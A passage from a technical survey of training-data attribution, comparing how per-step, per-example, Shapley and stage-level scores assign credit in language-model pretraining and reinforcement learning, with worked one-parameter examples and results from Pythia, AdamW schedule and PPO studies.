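The bracketed term points from the midpoint of the step to the final parameters. An example contributes positively if its part of the update points in broadly the same direction. The contributions of all examples across all steps add up to the squared distance between the initial and final parameters.

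In the one-parameter run, which ended at w = 1.25, the contributions are 1.5 for A's first use, −0.5 for B and 0.5625 for A's second use. Nishida and colleagues call examples with negative contributions "opponents", and B is one because it moved w away from 1.25. But the final model would have been worse without B, so the score measures progress towards the final parameters, not whether an example was useful.

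Public releases don't include the parameters at every step, so Nishida and colleagues use the midpoint between two neighbouring checkpoints and the example's gradient at the earlier one. They checked this approximation by rerunning three 1,000-step intervals of a 70-million-parameter model and saving every step. The correlation with the exact contributions was 0.62 for the interval starting at step 1,000, 0.81 at step 10,000 and 0.95 at step 100,000. Parameters move further between checkpoints early in training, which makes the early results the least reliable. The method also assumes SGD, but these models were trained with adaptive optimizers, and the check doesn't measure the resulting error.

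The analysis covered 18 training runs, each with 154 checkpoints over 143,000 steps. Six were runs of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The other 12 were PolyPythia runs, which repeat two of the smaller sizes with different initial parameters, data orders or both.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 and then declined. Opponents made up about 1% of texts or less for most of the first 70,000 steps, but 8% to 10% near the end. Difficult texts contributed relatively more in the middle of training. With scores rescaled within each interval, the fifth of texts with the highest perplexity accounted for about 20% of the total early on and 25% in the middle, while the share of the easiest fifth fell from 20% to 15%.

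Nishida and colleagues also sorted texts into 26 subjects, sampled equally from each, and looked at the highest and lowest 5% of contributions. In the first half of training, texts about science and computing were common among the lowest contributors. Later, these texts became less common among the lowest contributors and more common among the highest, while literature became more common among the lowest. They describe this as a crossover from literature to STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). They say it fits the common practice of adding more mathematics and code late in pretraining, but only an experiment could show whether this order improves the model.

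Nishida and colleagues call the patterns broadly consistent across runs. This holds best for the lowest contributors in models with at least 410 million parameters. In the two smallest models, science and computing became more common among the lowest contributors towards the end, the opposite of the crossover. The highest contributors did not change in the same direction across the six sizes. In the 160-million-parameter model, average contributions were high early and late instead of in the middle. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through the same phases more slowly. Repeated runs of the same size gave mostly similar results, except for one whose training had failed.

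The scores also depend on which checkpoint is the destination. Measuring distance to step 140,000 instead of step 143,000 gave almost identical rankings (correlation 0.997), but the correlation fell to 0.57 for step 120,000, −0.17 for step 70,000 and −0.55 for step 30,000. Some of this reversal is unavoidable, because four of the five intervals tested came after step 30,000. In those intervals, a text that moves the model further along in training will usually also move it away from its step-30,000 parameters.

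When Nishida and colleagues instead scored texts as TracIn does, by gradient alignment with the loss on unseen texts, they didn't consistently find the crossover. Texts on the same subject as the unseen ones were strongly overrepresented among the top scores early in training, especially for science, and less so later. This seems to conflict with the shift towards specialised text that Wang, Mittal and colleagues found, but the two findings may describe different periods of training. A Pythia run uses about 2.1 million tokens per step, so it gets through as much data in about 78 steps as they used in their 10,000.

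### Why the middle can look least or most influential

Data value embedding found that the middle of training had the least influence, while Nishida and colleagues found that it contributed the most. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Data value embedding | Nishida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Effect on the final model's test loss | Progress towards the final parameters |
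| Learning rate | Divided out | Included |
| Tokens per step | About 16,000 | About 2.1 million |
| Influence in the middle | Lowest | Highest in the 1.4-billion-parameter model |

The difference between early and late training can depend on what the score measures. Suppose a model with one parameter starts at w = 0 and trains for 20 steps on the same example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and (w − 1)²/2 as both the training loss and the test loss. The final model is the same whichever step is skipped, so every use of the example has the same removal effect. But the first use gets about 55 times as much immediate credit as the last, and it reduces the squared distance to the final parameters by about 900 times as much.

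Near the end of a run, progress towards the final parameters must be small because little distance remains. The effect of removing an example has no such limit, and if the removal happens late, few updates remain to shrink its effect. The two scores would therefore probably diverge late in training even if researchers computed both on the same run.

The learning rate matters most at the start. Wang and colleagues raised it gradually over the first 2,000 steps, about as long as their early phase of high influence. Dividing by a very small learning rate makes the scores much larger. At step 200, for example, the learning rate was about a tenth of its peak, so the normalised score greatly overstates the effect of skipping a text there. Nishida and colleagues leave the learning rate in, which lowers the early contributions.

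The "middle" also refers to very different amounts of training. In the run that Wang and colleagues analysed, step 20,000 came after about 330 million tokens, which a Pythia run uses in its first 156 steps. Nishida and colleagues found a peak at step 40,000, which came after about 84 billion tokens.

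## How much of the difference comes from the training schedule?

Developers usually raise the learning rate briefly at the start of a run and lower it for much of the rest. The same text therefore moves the parameters by different amounts at different steps, even if the model has as much to learn from it each time. With AdamW, one can calculate part of this effect without looking at the data.

### AdamW's final parameters as a weighted sum

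AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Write uₜ for the gradient part of the update, mₜ/(√vₜ + ε), and κ for the weight decay. One step is then:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜκ) · θₜ − ηₜuₜ

As Bergsma, Dey and colleagues show in *Straight to Zero* (2025), this makes the parameters a moving average of past updates. Let xₜ = −uₜ/κ, so that the step becomes:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜκ) · θₜ + ηₜκ · xₜ

Each step keeps most of the old parameters and replaces a small share, ηₜκ, with xₜ. After two steps:

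θ₂ = (1 − η₁κ)(1 − η₀κ) · θ₀ + (1 − η₁κ) · η₀κ · x₀ + η₁κ · x₁

Continuing to the end of training gives a weighted sum of all the updates, plus whatever remains of θ₀. The weight of update i is:

cᵢ = ηᵢκ · (1 − ηᵢ₊₁κ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂κ) ⋯ (1 − η_(T−1)κ)

The weight of the update at step i is the learning rate times the weight decay at that step, multiplied by the shrinkage at every later step. A high learning rate at step i raises this weight, while high learning rates at later steps lower it. The weights and the share left for the initial parameters θ₀ add up to 1.

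Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and a weight decay of 0.1. In one version the learning rate stays at 0.001, and in the other it falls in a straight line from 0.001 to zero. The table shows how much of the total weight falls in each part of the run:

| Part of training | Constant learning rate | Linear decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| 50–60% | 1.2% | 16.3% |
| 60–70% | 3.1% | 18.8% |
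| 70–80% | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| 80–90% | 23.3% | 13.2% |
| 90–100% | 63.2% | 4.9% |

With a constant learning rate, the last update has the most weight, and the last 6,900 or so updates have half of the total. If the learning rate decays to zero, the update at about step 68,400 has the most weight. Up to that step, each update has a slightly lower learning rate than the one before but is shrunk one time fewer, and the second effect is larger. After that step, the falling learning rate has the larger effect, and the updates' weights drop towards zero.

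### What the weights leave out

The weights measure what would be lost if one update were removed and all the others stayed the same, but in a real run, skipping a text also changes the later updates. *HYDRA* makes a similar simplification when it drops the Hessian.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, compared the shrinkage with actual forgetting. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on benchmark questions, some repeated 144 times, and then continued on clean text with four amounts of weight decay. More weight decay made the model forget the questions faster, as the formula predicts. But it always forgot them faster than the shrinkage alone would imply, and it forgot them even without weight decay. When the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the model never forgot the questions completely.

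Bordt and colleagues use the shrinkage as a minimum estimate of forgetting in runs too large for such experiments. By the end of training, the first 40% of updates had shrunk to almost nothing in OLMo-7B, and so had the first 10% in Llama 3 405B (assuming a weight decay of 0.1). They conclude that both models have probably forgotten the data from those periods. However, they point out that early data can still influence the final model by changing the path of training.

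### Re-evaluating a model on its own training data

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured how well finished models retain data from each part of training. A training re-evaluation curve plots the final model's loss on each training batch against the step that used it. The loss on early batches is usually about the same as on unseen text, and the curve dips later in the run. Because the batches are random samples from the same data, the curve would be flat if the model retained them all equally.

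They computed 578 of these curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. For a given type of schedule, the position of the dip depended mainly on 1/(ηκT), where η is the peak learning rate. This is roughly the fraction of the run over which AdamW averages its updates, and it equals 0.1 in the example above. Changes to the learning rate, weight decay or batch size had almost the same effect on the curve's shape if they changed this fraction by the same amount.

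The AdamW weights alone overstate how well the model retains early batches. Bergsma and colleagues therefore add a term for how far through training the batch came:

predicted curve = 1 − √cᵢ · (i/T)^m

Here cᵢ is rescaled, and a value of 1 means the model retained nothing specific to the batch. The exponent m has to be fitted. If m were 2, the extra term would be 0.25 for a batch halfway through the run and 0.81 for one at 90%. In the decay-to-zero example, this would move the lowest point of the curve from 68% of the way through training to about 84%.

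The rule for m uses AdamW's averaging fraction and the number of training tokens per parameter, and was fitted using only the 111-million-parameter models. It predicted the shapes of the curves for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters, with average correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. For the 610-million-parameter models the correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.84 when every run used the same value of m. These figures measure agreement in shape, so they don't show whether the method can predict how deep the dip is.

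The proposed explanation for the extra term is that an early update suited the parameters at the time but may not suit the final ones. Two 3.9-billion-parameter runs support this. Both used the same data, learning rates, weight decay and batch size, so their AdamW weights were identical. The curve for the run that started from random parameters dipped only near the end, while the curve for the run that started from a trained model closely followed the AdamW weights. The schedule can't explain this difference, since both runs used the same one. But the exponent does depend on the schedule. It was largest with a constant learning rate, probably because the parameters keep moving quickly until the end.

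### Retaining data and benefiting from it

Bergsma and colleagues suggest putting the best data where the curve is lowest. They tested this by training 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, including 5 billion from a code-rich mix. Each model received the code mix in a different tenth of the run. The loss on unseen text from the code mix was lowest when the mix came in the tenth where the curve was lowest, and this held under all three learning-rate schedules they tried.

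In one of these schedules, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, and the code mix worked best before the drop. This is evidence against always saving the best data for last. With linear decay to zero, the last tenth of training was still the best of the ten, even though the curve turned upwards at the very end.

They also continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model for 18 billion tokens, with 1.3 billion math-rich tokens placed either halfway through or at the end. Placing them halfway, where the curve was low, gave a slightly lower loss on unseen mathematical text at all three learning rates tested. At the highest learning rate, the model ended up worse at mathematics than before the extra training, even with the better placement.

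That same learning rate gave the lowest loss on the training batches. Retaining a batch is therefore different from learning something from it that helps on other data. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the two effects separately. Yang and colleagues fix a batch at one position, shuffle all the others, and average the final model's performance over many shuffles. They measure memorisation by performance on that batch and generalisation by performance on unseen data.

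This distinction may resolve an apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, who used data value embedding and found a brief period of high influence at the start of training. Bergsma and colleagues say that early batches have minimal influence on the final weights, and they propose their curves as a check on attribution methods. But data value embedding estimates the effect on unseen text, and a flat early curve doesn't rule out that effect. Wang and colleagues also divided their scores by the learning rate.

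### Memorisation profiles

A re-evaluation curve doesn't directly show how the model would have done on a batch without training on it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) had already estimated this without retraining in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. They used difference-in-differences, an econometric method that compares how treated and untreated groups change over the same period.

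Here the treatment is training on a batch at step g. Let Y_c(g) be the average log-probability that checkpoint c gives to the texts in that batch, and let Y_c(∞) be the average for texts the model never trains on. The estimate is:

memorisation at checkpoint c = [Y_c(g) − Y_(g−1)(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_(g−1)(∞)]

Suppose the batch's score rises from −3.0 just before the model trains on it to −2.5 at checkpoint c, while the score of the unseen texts rises from −3.1 to −2.7. The batch improved by 0.5 and the unseen texts by 0.4, so the memorisation effect is 0.1. A memorisation profile is the table of these estimates for each pair of training step and later checkpoint.

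The method relies on two assumptions:

- **Parallel trends:** without training on the batch, its average score would have changed by the same amount as that of the unseen texts.
- **No anticipation:** training on the batch has no effect before it happens.

Both are reasonable when a model trains once on shuffled data. But the estimates are averages over groups of texts, so they can't show how well the model memorised any particular text.

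Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so they treated all the batches between two checkpoints as one group. A group's immediate effect was stronger earlier in training and correlated with the learning rate. Much of this effect had faded by the end of the first epoch, when many groups had no detectable effect and the most recent groups had the largest effects. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest had no lasting memorisation. Memorisation profiles were similar enough across sizes that the 410-million-parameter model's profile could predict that of the 12-billion-parameter model.

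Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes the model learn new text more strongly but also overwrite more of the older text. This fits the AdamW weights, but they can't confirm it from their data because each Pythia run follows a single schedule, so the learning rate and the position in training change together. The first epoch also ended at step 95,000 of 143,000, before the learning rate had finished falling.

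Later studies have filled some of these gaps. Wei and colleagues made a randomised comparison using the six *Hubble* models that received the same texts at different times, so they didn't need the parallel-trends assumption. But those runs were designed to vary the timing of the texts, not the training schedule. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, cites evidence that memorisation doesn't depend only on how recently a model received a text. In that research, models absorbed text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they had more unused capacity earlier.

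*Straight to Zero* varies the learning rate schedule while keeping the data and its order the same. Its 610-million-parameter models fitted the last batches unusually well when the learning rate stayed constant or fell only to 10% of its peak. This extra fit disappeared when the rate decayed to zero, so recency alone can't explain it.

### Changing the data order and the schedule separately

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about useful data, as opposed to memorised data. The researchers trained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. They either saved the mathematics for a final stage containing nothing else or introduced it earlier, mixed with web text.

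When the learning rate fell throughout the extra training, introducing the mathematics earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics. When the learning rate was constant, saving the mathematics for the end gave the lowest loss on it. The same reversal appeared with three different amounts of mathematics and in a second type of model. The loss on web text generally rose under both schedules as the mathematics became more concentrated at the end. The design doesn't isolate timing completely, because moving the mathematics earlier also diluted it with web text.

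Other recent results also depend on the schedule. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares four runs with and without more curated data in the last 10% of training. The extra data improved benchmark scores when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then fell, but slightly lowered them with a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate was already low by then. Another solution, described in *Puro-2B* (2026), is to keep the learning rate constant while the best data arrives and average several late checkpoints. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) argues that studies of data order should always report their learning-rate schedule, because the effect of the order may depend on it.

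The extra retention of the last batches is therefore the part of an early-late difference most likely to disappear under another schedule. Saving valuable data for the end can also stop helping, or even do harm. Some forgetting caused by new data, or by large changes in the model since an early update, would probably remain. Nobody has measured how much each part contributes to the difference. There may be no single answer, because the learning rate also affects how quickly the model changes.

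Measuring how much the schedule contributes to the difference between showing a particular text early and showing it late takes at least four runs. The text appears early or late under each of two schedules, and everything else stays the same. Suppose that moving the text from early to late lowers the final test loss by 0.04 with a constant learning rate and by 0.01 with decay to zero. Changing the schedule then removes 0.03 of the benefit. The remaining 0.01 may still partly reflect something the two schedules share, such as weight decay.

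One could check this by comparing two steps with equal AdamW weights. In the decay-to-zero example, the updates at about steps 39,000 and 90,000 have the same weight. The earlier update is about six times as large when made, but later steps shrink it by about six times as much. If the same text had different effects at these two steps, the weights could not explain the difference, but AdamW's running averages of past gradients might still contribute. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes testing this by changing the data order while keeping the optimizer's state fixed, then changing the state while keeping the order fixed.

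## Should credit go to the example, to each use of it, or to something larger?

Rege separates three choices behind any attribution score: the unit that a researcher removes or reweights, what happens to the later training data after that change, and the outcome the researcher measures. Making one choice does not determine the others. The choice of unit matters most when someone has to act on a score. Deleting a document, moving it to a later stage and paying its author are different actions, and a score for one may be a poor guide to another.

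### The case for whole examples

People usually make decisions about whole examples rather than their use at particular training steps. Someone who asks a company to delete a document means every use of it, and a publisher who sells an archive sells whole texts. Ilyas and Engstrom's definition of data attribution also treats each example as a whole. They describe machine learning as choosing data, training on it and evaluating the result, and they define attribution as predicting the result from the choice of data. The input to that prediction has one entry for each possible training example and does not include the example's position in training.

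There is also a statistical argument that a text's position in training is often due to chance, because developers normally shuffle their data. The simplest measure that Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider, mean influence, averages outcomes over random initial parameters and batch orders. It is the difference between the average outcome with an example and the average without it.

Averaging over orders removes the step from the score. The one-parameter run uses A twice and B once, so shuffling can produce three orders:

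| Order | Final test loss | Test loss without B | Effect of removing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, A | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| A, B, A | 0.03125 | 0.125 | 0.09375 |
| A, A, B | 0.03125 | 0.125 | 0.09375 |
| Average | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

B has no effect in the first position, because w already equals B's target of 0, but it helps in the other two. Its average effect is 0.0625, whichever order the recorded run used. Basing payment on this average seems fairer than basing it on scores for single uses. If two people contribute identical texts and the shuffle puts one early and the other late, single-use scores could lead to different payments because of luck.

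However, mean influence is hard to measure for one example. If removing an example raises the average test loss by 0.001, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, it would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out removal is "not broken, just noisy", and find that common attribution methods can approximate the distribution of retrained models well.

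They also give a reason to expect timing to matter less in long runs. Suppose that SGD draws its batches independently from a fixed dataset, the learning rate falls towards zero slowly enough, and training settles at a local minimum. Under these and some further conditions, they prove that the unrolled estimate converges to the influence function, which has no step index, plus a part in directions where the loss is flat. That part can still depend on the history of the run. In a small regression problem on concrete strength, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the predictions.

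Language model pretraining often breaks these conditions, and when training has stages, developers choose their order deliberately. Averaging over every possible order would scatter midtraining data through the start of pretraining, which is not how the model was trained. It would make more sense to average only over the shuffling within each stage. The score would then depend on the stage in which an example is used, but not on the exact step.

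### The case for each use

For someone investigating a finished model, the recorded order of the training data is part of the model's history. The same data can help at one stage and harm at another, so a total over all of training can hide effects that cancel out. An example that scores 0.3 for an early use and −0.3 for a late one has a total of zero, the same as an example that had no effect at any stage. The total may be enough for a developer who can only keep or delete the example, but one who can move it to a different point in training, or stop using it after a certain point, needs the separate scores.

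In the one-parameter run, skipping A's first use lowers the final test loss from 0.03125 to 0, while deleting A raises it to 0.5. The score for the whole example is a good reason to keep A, but it doesn't show that the loss would have been lower if the run had used A once instead of twice.

Scores for pairs can also show how examples affect each other. Wang and colleagues suggest that a difficult example could strengthen or weaken the influence of related texts that came before it.

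The disadvantage is that a pair exists in only one run, so its score may be useless for the next.

### Why removal effects do not add up

A single table of scores for uses can't also give the removal effects of whole examples as its totals. The effects of skipping each of A's two uses alone add up to 0.0625, while removing A entirely raises the test loss by 0.46875. The remaining 0.40625 comes from the interaction between the two uses, partly in the parameters and partly in the test loss.

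Skipping both uses lowers the final w by 1.25, more than the separate changes' total of 1, because the last use can no longer make up for part of the missing first one. The curvature of the test loss adds to the discrepancy. A small decrease from w = 1.25 removes an overshoot, but a large one takes w far below the target. Even if w fell by exactly 1, the loss would rise by 0.25, which is 0.1875 more than the sum of the separate effects. The further fall of 0.25 in w accounts for the other 0.21875 of the discrepancy in loss.

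Each use of A partly substitutes for the other, and the same thing happens in data value embedding. Suppose a repeat of a text removes 20% of the first use's effect. Skipping only the first use changes the parameters by 0.8 units, and skipping only the repeat changes them by 1. Skipping both changes them by 2, because the repeat is no longer there to shrink the first change. A text that a developer repeats many times could therefore look dispensable at every use and still matter a great deal.

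The sum of the examples' separate effects can also be too large. Removing A raises the loss by 0.46875 and removing B raises it by 0.09375, a total of 0.5625. Removing both raises it by just 0.46875, because B helps only by correcting A's overshoot.

Immediate credits add up by construction. Write Lₜ for the test loss after t steps. The drops at successive steps are L₀ − L₁, L₁ − L₂ and so on, and in their sum every loss except the first and last cancels:

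(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_(T−1) − L_T) = L₀ − L_T

All the credits come from the same recorded run, so one use never has to stand in for another. (The total here is 0.46875, the same as A's removal effect, but that is a coincidence. Without A, w never leaves its starting point.)

Each removal effect, by contrast, compares the recorded run with a different alternative run. The effects add up if we remove the uses one after another and compare each new run with the previous one. Removing A's first use and then its last gives −0.03125 for the first and 0.5 for the last. Removing them in the opposite order gives 0.375 for the first and 0.09375 for the last. Both pairs add up to 0.46875, but the split depends heavily on the order of removal.

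### Uses as players in a Shapley game

The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all the orders in which the players could join. Researchers who apply it to whole training runs usually make each example a player, but they could make each example-time pair a player instead. In the one-parameter run this gives three players, and the utility of a set is the drop in test loss when training uses only those steps:

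| Steps used | Final w | Drop in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| None, or B only | 0 | 0 |
| A's first use only | 1 | 0.5 |
| A's last use only | 1 | 0.5 |
| A's first use and B | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Both uses of A | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| B and A's last use | 1 | 0.5 |
| All three | 1.25 | 0.46875 |

The resulting values differ from those for whole examples:

| Score | A, first use | A, last use | Total for A | B |
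|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate credit | 0.500 | 0.094 | 0.594 | −0.125 |
| Removal effect, one use at a time | −0.031 | 0.094 | 0.063 | 0.094 |
| Removal effect, whole examples | | | 0.469 | 0.094 |
| Shapley value, pairs as players | 0.198 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 0.010 |
| Shapley value, examples as players | | | 0.422 | 0.047 |

Both versions of the Shapley value distribute the full drop of 0.469, but B's share is 4.5 times as large when the players are examples as when they are individual uses. B is useful only if both uses of A are present. Those uses always join together when A is a single player. If they are separate players, B sometimes joins after only one of them, and B then either makes no difference or makes the result worse.

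The efficiency axiom guarantees that the shares add up to the total, but the shares, and any payments based on them, still depend on what counts as a player. If A's two uses were copies of a text that its owner sold under two names, the owner would collect 0.458 instead of 0.422.

In-Run Data Shapley doesn't have this problem, because its utility is the sum of a separate utility for each step. Uses at different steps don't interact in this utility, so an example's value is the sum of its uses' values whether the players are examples or individual uses. But the method can ignore interactions between steps only because it treats the parameters at each step as fixed.

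Treating each pair of an example and a step as a player would answer Wang, Mittal and colleagues' objection about the sequence of batches, because every pair includes its step. However, 1,000 steps with 16 examples each would give 16,000 players, and every subset of those players would need its own training run. The symmetry axiom would also no longer guarantee equal values for identical texts, because the same text can have different effects at different steps.

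### The case for groups and stages

A developer planning the next run needs patterns that will recur. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues found that the rankings of individual blocks did not carry over between runs, but patterns by type of data did. These patterns changed as the model learned. Worked examples were most overrepresented among the highest and lowest scores before the model could solve any test problems, and isolated facts were when it began to solve them. Once the model had largely learned the skill, each type's share of the extreme scores moved closer to its share of the data.

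Scores can also cancel out across a group, as they did for the worked examples, which were indispensable but had an average score near zero. An average over a group's members can't replace an experiment that removes the group. The larger the group, the more interactions there can be like the one between A's two uses.

Scores computed within one stage of training can miss the effect of an earlier stage. Lee and colleagues trained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, neither containing arithmetic, and then gave both the same 800 steps of mathematical training. The model trained first on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. Within the mathematical stage of both runs, MAGIC predicted the effects of removing data almost perfectly, with an LDS above 0.99. But those scores don't account for the gap between the two models, which came from the data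 used before that stage.

The choice of groups is also open to question. Worked examples had the same format as the test, so their importance may partly reflect the format rather than the arithmetic. Defining stages by step number creates a similar problem, because another run may reach the same point in learning earlier or later. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee and colleagues want to attribute a behaviour both to the data behind it and to the period when that data had its effect. The natural unit for that purpose is a type of data within a stage of learning. This unit is large enough that it might recur in another run, and it still allows for the same data helping early and harming late.

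### When the model generates its own data

Reinforcement learning leaves less choice about which unit to credit. An agent takes actions, receives rewards, and trains to make well-rewarded actions more likely. For a language model, the actions are the words of an answer. The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy. In each round of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, the current policy first produces a buffer of new experience. The training program uses this buffer for several updates, discards it, and starts the next round with the updated policy.

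A sample from the fifth round is generated by the policy at that time and normally isn't used again, so it is already tied to one point in training. Averaging over data orders would make little sense, because there is no fixed dataset to shuffle.

Training on an example also affects which data comes later, so replaying the recorded data can give a different answer from letting the altered learner gather its own. Rege argues that recorded data is still enough if the learner affects future data only through its choice of actions. A researcher can then reweight each recorded continuation by how much more or less likely the altered policy is than the original to take the same actions. Training a language model on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed reward model seems to meet this condition. But each weight is a product over all the later actions, so in a long run a few continuations could dominate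 the estimate.

#### Attribution within one round

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by scoring data only within its own round. Their unit is a record, which contains a state, the action taken there, the reward, and some quantities calculated from them. They apply TracIn to the round's updates and replace the test loss with a target that stands in for the agent's total reward:

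f(θ) = average of log π(a | s) · Â(s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and Â is the advantage, an estimate of how much better that action is than the policy's usual action in that state. A record gets a positive score if training on it makes better-than-usual actions more likely.

The most harmful records often had inaccurate advantages, such as a positive advantage for moving away from the goal. The kinds of records that were useful also changed during training. In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues looked for the records that most helped an agent learn to slow down behind another car. At first these were records in which slowing down had a positive advantage, or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later they came mostly from similar traffic situations, and near the end they showed no clear pattern.

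Dropping harmful records in every round let agents match ordinary PPO in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. It also cut the total running time for making a 2.7-billion-parameter language model less toxic to roughly a quarter. But dropping every record with a negative score often worked less well than dropping only some of them, probably because the records' combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so they can't be used to work out how the final agent would have differed without a record.

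Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, use a larger unit, the rollout, which is a language model's complete answer to a question, including its reasoning. They compare each rollout's gradient with the gradient on solutions that people prefer, discard rollouts whose gradients point the other way, and give more weight to those whose gradients agree most. Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset in their main comparison, exact-match accuracy was 3 to 13 percentage points higher than with ordinary PPO. Some of this gain may come from the preferred solutions, which ordinary PPO doesn't use during training.

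#### Following a sample through later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, provide the missing counterfactual by removing one occurrence of a sample from one batch and letting the altered policy collect its own data in later rounds. They define the sample's influence as the resulting change in the final policy's performance. In a simulated moon landing, two samples that looked harmful in the short term were beneficial over more rounds. Short-term scores also tended to overrate samples from late in an episode.

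To estimate this influence without retraining, they follow a small change Δ in the parameters through the later updates. In the rounds after the sample's own, each update changes Δ as follows:

Δ ← (I − ηH) · Δ + R · Δ₀

R = −η · average of ∇ℓ(x) ∇log π(x)ᵀ over the samples x in the batch

The first term is the same as in unrolling. In the second term, Δ₀ is the change in the parameters at the start of the round, when the policy collected its data, and π(x) is the probability of the action in sample x. If Δ₀ makes that action more likely, the altered policy would produce such samples more often, so their gradients get more weight.

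Liu and colleagues tested the estimates on two simulated robots by removing data, retraining for two consecutive rounds, and letting the retrained policies collect new data in the second:

| Method | LDS, four-legged robot | LDS, two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, first term only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both terms | 0.19 | 0.22 |

All of these correlations are low, perhaps partly because newly collected data adds randomness that no method can predict. Following the change through later updates helped, but accounting for changes in the data made almost no difference.

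This is compatible with Rege's proof that replay can get even the sign wrong. The altered policy had only one round in which to collect different data, and this version of PPO penalises large changes in the policy. Rege also proves that the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as steps are small and the policy never becomes almost certain of its actions. The second term could matter much more over many rounds or with larger steps, and Liu and colleagues leave open when it would.

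They also used the estimates to filter data. Their program trains for up to five rounds, scores the samples from every round, removes the most harmful ones, and repeats the rounds from the same starting point. On six standard tasks, this method needed 25% to 55% less data than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance, and less than single-round filtering on every task. It took less time than ordinary PPO on four of the six.

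#### Exact answers for a simple agent

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, studied a simulated driving agent simple enough for exact answers. The agent keeps a table with a value for every combination of situation and action, and each update changes one entry. Irfan and colleagues replayed the recorded updates without some of those that involved hazards such as leaving the road. For 25 of the 47 decisions they examined, omitting just one such update, or only its penalty, changed the decision.

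In one case, the agent steered left and braked instead of accelerating straight ahead. In episode 435, it had accelerated in the same situation and driven off the road. Skipping only the update from that experience reversed the agent's preference. Keeping the update but removing the penalty did not, so the replay could also separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the update.

The replay shows that single uses can explain decisions clearly, but this is much easier with a table than with a neural network, where each update changes parameters that many decisions share. The method also holds the recorded experience fixed, so it doesn't account for how the altered agent would have explored. Although single updates explained many individual decisions, the agent's overall success depended on the updates as a group. With all its experience, the agent completed the full driving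 task from 33 of 40 starting positions. After Irfan and colleagues left out all the hazardous updates from the last part of training, it never completed the task.

#### Finding the steps but not the rollouts

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a language model with a behaviour whose cause was known. Nautiyal first used a short round of supervised training to link the word "frobnitz" in a prompt to the nonsense word "QZXBT" in the answer. Then, for the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, some of the model's answers could earn a bonus reward for including "QZXBT", and the model learned to produce it when a prompt contained "frobnitz". An attribution method should be able to identify the answers that earned the bonus.

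Those answers did matter as a group. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without them reduced the behaviour's frequency by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

BehaviorTrace, Nautiyal's evaluation system, compares attribution methods with a control that ranks steps by the size of their gradients and takes no account of the behaviour. The table gives the share of top-ranked answers that had really earned the bonus:

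| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Chance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The control did at least as well as the best attribution method in two of the three runs. This is because the training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards, so a group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing to the update. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps that used it tended to have larger gradients. Both rankings therefore identified steps where the model was learning something, but didn't show what it learned.

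Every method performed at about chance within the early period that contained the bonus. This was unavoidable because the experiment recorded one gradient per step and all the answers in a step received the same score.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each answer, using newly generated answers because the training logs did not include the originals. After adjustment for the answers' fluency, gradient direction distinguished answers with the behaviour from the others in two runs. Gradient size also did so in two runs, but not the same two. Generating new answers from the same checkpoint could change a positive result to one close to chance.

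The gradient of the nonsense word alone was more consistent. When Nautiyal defined the behaviour using real answers that contained the word, this gradient pointed towards the behaviour in all three runs. A whole answer may therefore be too large a unit for assigning credit when a behaviour depends on a single word.

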